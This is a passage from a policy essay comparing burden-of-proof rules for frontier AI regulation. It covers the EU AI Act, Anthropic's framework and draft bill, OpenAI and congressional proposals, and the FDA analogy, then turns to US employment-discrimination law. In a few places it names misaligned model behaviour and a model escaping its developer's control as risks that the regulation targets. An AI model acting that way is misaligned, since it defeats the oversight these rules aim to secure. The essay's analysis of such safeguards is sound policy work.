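The statement puts the burden of persuasion on anyone who wants to build superintelligence, and that burden is much heavier than the one Wasil and colleagues propose. Their scheme would let a developer win approval with good enough evidence about its own system, whereas the statement would require scientists in general to agree, and even then the public could refuse. The ban also applies to development, so a company could not build the system first and then test its safety. But the statement does not specify who would decide when a consensus exists, and it does not cover less capable models.

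Polls suggest that many people like the general idea. In one poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development (quoted in a comment on plex's 2025 forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*). In an earlier poll, from January 2022, 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA does with drugs (described in a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*). But "proven safe" could mean anything from a clean test report to a mathematical guarantee, so people who agreed with the phrase may have had very different rules in mind.

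In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, including internal deployment. They did not specify who should bear the burden of proof. Congress could meet their requests by requiring a licence, which would make the developer show that its model met the standards, or by letting companies release models and punishing violations, which would require the government to show that a model fell short.

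OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but developers would not have to convince the evaluator that a model is safe. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate the models and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

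In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". That is at least a burden of production. It would become a burden of persuasion if someone outside the company could reject the demonstration and stop the release, which the post does not propose. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to impose "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", meaning that a model would have to pass tests of whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. This goes somewhat further than the post, which describes such a gate as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before using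 it more widely inside the company.

Members of Congress have mostly discussed new powers for the government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The bill is known only from a Reuters report. Developers could release a model unless the government blocked it, which the government could do for certain models that it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, where it would probably have to show why the decision was wrong.

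The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives places a heavier burden on the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after making a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination but would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless renewed. If the evidence was too weak to support a finding, the model would stay on the market.

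Mandatory access for federal officials would not settle the matter either. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Warner's office told the local press that Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

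Even guaranteeing officials 45 days of access to a model before release would not shift the burden of persuasion unless they could also refuse the release. The developer would have to hand over the model, but could release it after the 45 days even if officials were still undecided.

### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of the rule often point to medicines, which a company cannot sell in the United States without FDA approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how well the comparison holds. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Controlling market entry lets the regulator insist on good tests, and the test results let it make informed decisions. A drug company also expects to need approval for its next product, which gives it a reason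 to behave well even when its current products are profitable.

Requiring proof of safety before release works for drugs under conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think AI does not yet meet. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether the original developer or the company that made the change must prove it safe. Approval before release might also come too late for AI. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without endangering many people, but thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.

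Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and a large trial can show how often it occurs. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell found no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers tend to examine dangers they have already imagined, as banking regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative analysis. Without such analysis, a developer would have serious difficulty showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

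A drug company must show the FDA that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so the agency may approve a cancer treatment that kills some patients if it saves more. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers show only that risk stays below set limits, so even a very useful model would fail if it exceeded them. A strict limit is easier to defend for AI than for medicine, because patients can choose whether to take a risky drug, but a water utility's customers cannot choose whether attackers use a risky model. Still, a regulator that never considered benefits would sometimes block a model that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

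Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Nor did countries simply compete to offer the weakest rules, since Europe once had looser drug approval than the United States and later moved towards the American model. Starting with lighter rules for AI, as American drug regulation did, could help regulators develop tests and learn what to look for, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

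*Certified Safe* (2024) also supports approval regulation for frontier AI in stages, and lists preparatory steps that governments should pursue first. It notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals show that a regulator can assess AI built for a defined medical purpose, which is a much narrower task than assessing a model that people can use for almost anything.

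### Delay and the advantage to large firms

Opponents of approval object mainly to delay. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 nine days before the United States did in December 2020, while thousands of people were dying every day. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main expense of approval regulation is the experiments a firm must complete before the agency decides. Faster review would therefore save less time than critics might hope, unless the agency also required less evidence.

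The best-known delay in AI is the removal of Anthropic's Fable 5, which remained under export controls for 18 days in June 2026. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) treats that episode and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as signs that the United States already had an "FDA for AI" in practice. Londoño also opposes formal approval, but concedes that the FDA's process gives companies due process and some predictability, which the White House's did not. The 18 days are therefore weak evidence of how long a review would take under a published standard, though they show that customers can lose a model suddenly without one.

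Delaying a release can also make people less safe. Lehane describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier models can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful hacking abilities spread. A water utility, for example, might want to use a model to find flaws in its pump controls before an attacker uses a similar model to find them. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving a model for selected defenders first, much as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to chosen organisations. The developer would then have to prove less, because it is easier to show that a model is safe with a few hundred vetted users than with everyone.

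Regulators can also save time by approving a product early and requiring more tests later, as drug regulators do. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). A company has less reason to finish its tests once it is selling the product. An AI regulator that relied on later testing would need its approvals to expire unless the developer supplied the results.

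The other main objection is that only large firms can afford the burden. If a safety case cost $20 million to prepare, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but triple the cost of a $10 million one. Supporters reply that the rule need not apply to small developers. Bengio and colleagues would focus on the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and protect low-risk uses and academic research from needless bureaucracy. Wasil and colleagues also limit their proposal to advanced, high-risk systems.

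That reply works as long as only expensive models are dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier models have been getting more expensive to train, which favours a few rich firms, but that better algorithms could let smaller organisations build capable models for less. If Congress exempted cheap models, it might miss some dangerous ones. If it applied the rule to any model with a dangerous capability, a small developer could face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Public money could pay for some of the testing, as it would under OpenAI's plan for CAISI.

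An approval system also needs enough inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and suggest that oversight may be easier in an industry with only a few firms. A regulator could then have an interest in keeping the industry concentrated, even if the law required it to protect competition.

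## The view that the burden should move when there are grounds for concern

Some proposals split the burden of proof between the two sides. Someone must first show a limited reason for concern, such as a worrying test result, and the developer, which has better evidence, must then answer it. In the invented dispute, the simulated break-in could be enough to require an answer.

Dividing the burden can avoid the main weakness of each alternative. Objectors must first raise a specific concern, which rules out vague fears. Once they do, the developer can no longer win by withholding its files.

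Dividing the work can also be much cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers release 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and that a full safety case costs $20 million. Requiring one for every model would cost $2 billion. If a cheap screening test flags 12 models and only those need a safety case, those cases would cost $240 million. But if the test flags only four of the five dangerous models, the fifth is released without further scrutiny. Any rule of this kind can miss a dangerous model in this way. How much evidence should trigger the requirement is a separate question.

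Legislators and companies have proposed both rules that move only the burden of production and rules that also move the burden of persuasion.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a rebuttable presumption that moves the burden of persuasion. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, in a class with stricter rules, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

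The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must supply the first evidence against itself by notifying the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. No outsider has to find evidence of danger, and the developer knows how much computation it used because it had to plan and pay for it. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the presumption even if nobody has tested it.

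Under Article 52, the developer can contest the classification by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Act defines systemic risks broadly, to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The developer therefore has to disprove more than the law presumed, because the computation raises a presumption about what the model can do, while the developer must provide evidence about the risks that follow.

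If the Commission finds the developer's arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the stricter class. A developer that leaves the Commission undecided therefore loses, as it would under Morgan's theory of presumptions. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it would ordinarily have to show that the Commission made an error.

A developer that loses this argument can keep its model on the market but takes on further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are costly but much less drastic than a ban, which makes it easier to justify a strict presumption based on evidence as crude as a count of computing operations. The Commission can still ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and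 can fine one that refuses. Before asking, it must conclude that the step is necessary and appropriate, so it cannot rely on the presumption alone.

A model below the threshold enters the stricter class only if the Commission places it there, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission uses criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Two equally capable models could face opposite burdens because one was trained more efficiently and so fell below the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold as training methods improve, but it would probably be reacting to models already on sale.

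### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed a more elaborate division of work in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the U.S. federal government. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

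The developer would bear a burden of production before anyone had raised a concern. It would publish its test results and, at least every six months, a report on the risks that remained despite its safeguards. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. The water utilities could read this review, though they still couldn't inspect the model.

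The framework offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous model, most of which rely on a government agency that could act against four kinds of violation. Three concern poor evidence: the developer has not completed or published the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth occurs when the developer or the evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or ban it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

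Under this scheme, a developer could lose permission to deploy its next model for failing to produce proper evidence, even if no one had shown that the model was dangerous. But a competent evaluation with an inconclusive result would not count as a violation. If an evaluator with full access studied the two conflicting tests in the hypothetical dispute and could not decide between them, the release would go ahead.

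Who has to persuade a court depends on the enforcement powers a legislature gives the agency. If the agency can impose penalties itself, the developer has to challenge them in court. If the agency can act only by filing a lawsuit, it has to persuade a judge. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests a compromise: the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

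Under another option, the agency could not rely on its own assessment of the risk, so the evaluator's conclusion could decide the outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may shop for lenient evaluators. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that legislators explore licensing. It also opposes treating compliance as a defence under state liability law, so a utility harmed by an approved model could still sue.

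### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson described it as the framework's proposals written as legislation, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The framework had offered a choice of enforcement powers, and the draft adopted one of the narrowest.

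Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the release. No other department or agency could suspend the model.

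According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The evaluator's report would not move the burden of proof to the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that the department would have to make its own detailed case, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Even if an evaluator warned of an imminent catastrophe, the developer could win without offering any evidence if the judge remained unconvinced. The draft divides the work of finding evidence, but it puts the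 burden of persuasion on whoever wants to stop a release, as supporters of permissionless innovation would.

The FRONTIER Act in the House would give the government a much stronger starting position, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without going to court first. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model unless the department won in court.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement reproduced in full by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent its abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses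 the power.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that ordinary workplace hazards are a poor guide to dangers that could be irreversible. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, the Secretary of Labor can obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He would replace improvised orders like the one against Fable 5 with a formal procedure that lets the government take a model down and then quickly defend the decision in court. His argument is persuasive for an imminent catastrophe, because a few days' delay harms a developer far less than an epidemic harms everyone else. It is weaker when officials can call almost any danger imminent, so the court would need a firm deadline.

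Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to how the judge would weigh the consequences. Hashim reports that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could still consider that harm, since it is the reason for the petition, but the one-sided requirement could lead the judge to favor release in a close case.

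### Objections to the thresholds and the author

TechSpot mocked the harm thresholds, remarking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law and that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. The comparison with California is less reassuring than it looks, because SB 53 uses the thresholds to help determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, while the draft would use them to limit which risks the government could act on before anyone was hurt.

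Suppose the department could prove that a model was about to help attackers disable several pumping stations, causing $200 million in damage but no deaths or serious injuries. It still could not get an order. The word "imminent" would exclude other cases. A model that steadily made it easier to build a biological weapon might eventually lead to thousands of deaths, but the department might be unable to show that any particular attack was close.

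Other critics objected to Anthropic's role in writing the rules. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gave the company some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Critics had already raised Anthropic's interests when it released the June framework. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, in The Next Web, described a company preparing to go public and trying to shape a debate that was moving ahead without it. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it.

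A company's interests don't show that its proposal is wrong, and Anthropic's framework included options that would have constrained the company more tightly. The differences between the framework and the draft are better evidence. The framework recommended standards for evaluators and suggested exploring licences, but the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The framework also recommended that Congress override state laws only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting without meeting that condition. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks.

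Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like to see in law. In November the company's chief executive published a longer list of principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them placing evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access.

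### The Senate talks of September 2026

A few weeks before the leak, Senate negotiators had discussed giving the government a stronger position. Their proposal would have created a "duty of care", a legal obligation on developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could have requested proof that a developer was taking those steps and sent government auditors to test its products. The reported terms did not require the secretary to show any sign of danger first. The proposal comes close to placing a general burden on developers to prove safety, but they would have had to prove only that they were taking reasonable precautions, and a company that does so can still build a dangerous model.

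If the government blocked a model, the company would have had to challenge the decision in federal court. If the evidence were evenly balanced, a judge would ordinarily leave the block in place, but under Anthropic's draft the judge would let the release proceed. But the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. Reuters also could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which a court would need to know to apply the duty.

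The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They faced a short congressional calendar and a president who said on 14 September that the government already had adequate tools. They also disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

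By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the committee would take no action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, later released her own framework for catastrophic risks. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

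### A heavier burden for closed developers

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, the computer scientist Singhal (2026) proposed moving the burden after harm has occurred. A developer could choose to register its training methods and how it runs its models with a public authority, which would judge the developer against a recognised standard. A developer that kept these practices closed would be accountable for every reported effect of its model, unless it could show that the model did not cause the harm.

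Like the presumption for patented processes, the proposal rests on the argument that the party that keeps its methods secret should have to explain them. It also gives developers a reason to disclose before anything goes wrong. For example, a water utility suing a closed developer over a disabled pumping station would only have to report that the model had contributed to the damage. The developer might be able to rebut the claim if its records covered everything the attacker had asked the model to do.

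But Singhal requires only a weak first showing, with no conditions like those in section 295, so a developer might have to answer thousands of mistaken or malicious reports. Requiring some evidence that the attacker had used the model would rule out many of them.

The proposal also doesn't say when a harm counts as caused by the model. An attack on a pumping station might depend on the attacker's skill, the utility's outdated software and the model's advice. Singhal argues in the rest of the paper that an AI model never acts alone and that responsibility lies with many people. If so, a closed developer could almost never show that its model had no part in a harm, and no one could show that the model was the sole cause. A court would need a rule for dividing responsibility, and the paper doesn't give one. Singhal accepts that the choice between registering and bearing this burden would slow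 development.

### Where the three views part

The proposals all require developers to prove or disclose something, but they differ in what triggers the process and who must persuade the decision-maker.

| Proposal | First showing | Who answers | Who must persuade | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–52 | Training took more than 10^25 operations | Developer | Developer, that the model presents no systemic risks | European Commission |
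| Anthropic's framework | Poor or missing evidence, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Developer | Agency if it must sue; developer if it must challenge a penalty | Agency or court, depending on the option |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluator reports an imminent risk | Commerce Department, with its own case; the developer may contest it | Commerce Department | Federal judge |
| Senate talks | Commerce secretary requests proof; no sign of danger needed | Developer, with proof of reasonable steps | Unsettled; ordinarily the developer if it challenges a block | Commerce secretary, then a federal court |
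| Singhal's proposal | Someone reports a harm | Closed developer | Closed developer, that its model did not cause the harm | Not specified |

Supporters of the three views disagree about what missing evidence should mean. Those who would make critics prove danger treat a lack of evidence as a reason to allow a release, while those who would make developers prove safety treat it as a reason to refuse one. For supporters of a divided rule, it depends on why the evidence is missing. If the developer failed to test or withheld its results, they would count that against the developer, but they disagree about what to do when everyone has tested properly and the result is still unclear. The EU would then impose extra duties, and Anthropic's draft would let the release go ahead.

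They also disagree about whether outsiders can detect danger in time. A divided rule works only if someone can first show grounds for concern. If independent evaluators and researchers usually notice the warning signs, the rule protects people and is much less burdensome than demanding full proof for every model. But if dangerous models often look harmless until someone misuses them, the burden may not move until after the harm. That possibility is the main reason to make developers prove safety from the beginning.

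Finally, some people most fear the release of a dangerous model, while others most fear needless delay or officials who abuse a power to block releases. A rule that divides the burden of proof does not settle this disagreement, because whoever writes it must still decide whether the model stays available while the two sides argue.

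## Discrimination law and how much must be shown first

American courts have divided the burden of proof between workers and employers for more than fifty years. The employer usually knows why it rejected an applicant, and the applicant usually doesn't. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. When a worker alleges intentional discrimination under this law, only the burden of production can shift to the employer. The burden of persuasion can shift as well if the worker challenges a neutral rule that excludes one group more than another.

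### Intentional discrimination

The procedure for intentional discrimination claims comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a black mechanic, worked for an aircraft manufacturer from 1956 until it laid him off in 1964. He protested that its employment practices were racist and took part in a "stall-in", blocking the roads to the plant with other demonstrators' cars during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, and it turned him down because of the protests.

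The Court held that an applicant makes a prima facie case by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. Green could establish all four facts without knowing what any manager had been thinking.

The employer must then give a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. McDonnell Douglas cited the stall-in, and the Court considered that sufficient. But Green was entitled to try to prove that this reason was a pretext for racial discrimination. Evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had committed comparably serious acts against it would have been especially useful. The company's earlier treatment of Green and statistics about its employment of black workers could also have helped. The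 Court sent the case back for a new trial on whether the company's reason was a pretext.

The employer has to offer evidence of a reason for its decision, but does not have to persuade the court that it acted on that reason. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a state agency had dismissed a woman during a reorganisation and kept a man as the only professional employee in her division. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to prove its reasons by a preponderance of the evidence, and also prove that the man was better qualified. The Supreme Court held that the agency only had to introduce evidence of a reason that, if believed, would justify a judgment in its favour. If an employer offers no reason and the court believes the worker's evidence, the employer loses.

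This is Thayer's theory of presumptions, and the Court cited him in a footnote. The theory's consequences became clearer in the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a halfway house for prisoners, lost his job after a series of disciplinary actions. The trial judge found that the employer had not given its real reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor punished for his subordinates' mistakes, and his boss had provoked the quarrel that led to his dismissal. But the judge thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal, and ruled for the employer because Hicks had not proved that it was racial.

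The appeals court held that Hicks should win automatically once he had discredited every reason the employer gave. The Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. It held that the presumption of discrimination requires the employer to give a reason, and once the employer does, the presumption "drops out of the picture", even if the reason is unconvincing. A court that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination without further proof, but it doesn't have to.

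The dissenting justices objected that this would benefit employers who gave false evidence. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that a company is not necessarily lying when a court disbelieves one of its managers, and that Title VII makes employers liable for discrimination, not for giving unconvincing explanations. He conceded that a defendant could get "a chance at the factfinder" by committing perjury.

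An AI law that followed *Hicks* would have the same weakness, but the burden of production would still require the developer to commit to a specific explanation, backed by evidence, which its opponents could then challenge.

### A first showing that grew harder

Courts can make a light first showing heavier when they apply it. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's juvenile corrections agency. The agency gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts agreed that this would ordinarily make a prima facie case. They ruled against her because, as a member of a majority group, she also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. She could have done so with statistics, for example, or with evidence that a gay person had made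 the decision.

In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement, which five federal appeals courts had adopted or endorsed. Title VII protects "any individual", and the Court found nothing in the law that lets judges demand more evidence from some workers than from others. The decision changed "the starting point of the analysis", according to the law firm Woods Rogers in *One Year After Ames*, but workers must still prove that discrimination occurred.

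Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the result but criticised the whole *McDonnell Douglas* procedure. He pointed out that judges had invented it without any basis in Title VII's text. They designed it for trials without a jury, but courts now use it mostly to decide whether a case should go to trial. At that stage, a worker should need only enough evidence to create a genuine dispute about the facts, but the procedure's wording suggests that the worker must already prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence.

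Thomas's other main objection is that looking for a pretext can miss real discrimination. Under Title VII, a worker wins by showing that race was one motive, even if the employer's stated reason was also genuine. A judge who asks only whether the stated reason was false may dismiss such a claim. Thomas also described decades of confusion in the lower courts and noted that the Supreme Court had never required anyone to use the procedure.

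Only two justices signed that opinion, and the procedure remains in wide use. But the history shows a risk in drafting a trigger for AI. If a statute required "credible evidence of danger" without defining it, judges might gradually add conditions that few affected parties could meet. A fixed list of facts would be harder for judges to add to, but it could exclude dangers its drafters did not foresee.

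### Neutral rules with unequal effects

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a utility company required a high school education or a pass on two written tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements shut out a disproportionate number of black workers. The workers did not have to show that the company intended to exclude them. The Supreme Court held that an employer using such requirements had the burden of showing that they had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".

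This kind of claim is called disparate impact. It suits cases where nobody knows, or can prove, what the decision-maker was thinking. It is a closer analogy for AI than the law on intentional discrimination, because a model can be dangerous even if nobody had a bad motive.

Eighteen years later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win. Salmon canneries in Alaska hired mostly Filipino and Alaska Native workers for the canning lines and mostly white workers for other, better-paid jobs. The two groups had separate dormitories and mess halls. The cannery workers blamed the racial divide in jobs on practices including nepotism, a preference for rehiring former employees and separate hiring channels.

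The Court first rejected the workers' statistics. At one cannery, nonwhite people made up 52% of the cannery workers but only about 15% to 17% of new hires for medical and office jobs. The majority said that these hires should be compared with qualified people in the labour market, since someone who packs fish may not be qualified to work as a doctor. The Court then held that the workers had to identify each practice they were challenging and show that it had a significant effect of its own. Finally, it held that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business reason, and that the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers. It said that earlier decisions that seemed to put that burden on employers should have been read as referring to the burden of producing evidence.

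The majority did not think it was too burdensome for workers to prove the effect of each practice separately, because they could demand the employer's files before trial and federal guidelines required many employers to record the effects of their hiring methods. But the majority acknowledged in a footnote that seasonal jobs like these might be exempt from some of the record-keeping. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the required proof would be impossible in this case.

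In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overturned the ruling on the burden of persuasion. Under the amended statute, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), the worker must demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "demonstrates", which the statute uses for both sides, as meeting "the burdens of production and persuasion".

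A worker who claims that a test causes a disparity loses if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced. If the worker proves it, the employer must then prove that the business needs the test, and loses if that evidence is evenly balanced. An employer that proves necessity can still lose if the worker proves that another practice would serve the business with less unequal effects and the employer refuses to adopt it.

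Under a similar rule for AI, the water utilities would have to persuade the hearing officer that the model helps attackers, and then the developer would have to persuade the officer that its safeguards were adequate. Each side would carry the burden on the question it was better placed to answer. But the rule would not help the utilities if the evidence on whether the model helps attackers was evenly balanced, as it is in the invented dispute.

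### Practices that nobody can separate

Congress kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, but added an exception. If the worker demonstrates that the elements of an employer's decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

The exception could matter a good deal for hiring software. Suppose a program reads applicants' CVs, scores their recorded interviews and combines the results with an estimate of how long each person will stay. The employer sees only the final ranking and has kept no record of the separate scores. A rejected applicant who shows that the ranking disadvantages women could ask the court to analyse it as a whole. The employer would then have to justify the ranking, which would be hard if it couldn't explain how the program worked.

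Opacity alone does not satisfy the exception. The applicant has the burden of persuasion that the elements cannot be separated, and may need an expert and access to the software to meet it. An employer could reply that engineers can switch off each component in turn and measure what changes. If that works, the applicant must analyze each component separately. If the employer used a single model, the applicant may not need the exception, because the model is itself one particular practice. A court can examine the model's effects by comparing the applicants it assessed with those it selected, even if nobody understands its calculations.

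### How large a difference is enough

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for enforcement. Under this rule, they generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A rate below that threshold does not by itself prove a violation.

Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 men who apply and 40 of 100 women. The women's hiring rate divided by the men's is 40/60, or 0.67. This is below 0.8, so the result fails the rule.

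A statistical test measures how easily chance could produce the difference. The employer hired 100 people from a pool that was half women, so if sex made no difference, about 50 of them should have been women. That number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 3.5. The employer hired 40 women, 10 fewer than expected, which is a gap of about 2.8 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to explain by chance.

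The two measures can disagree:

| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,800 of 10,000 | 0.97 | 2.9 |

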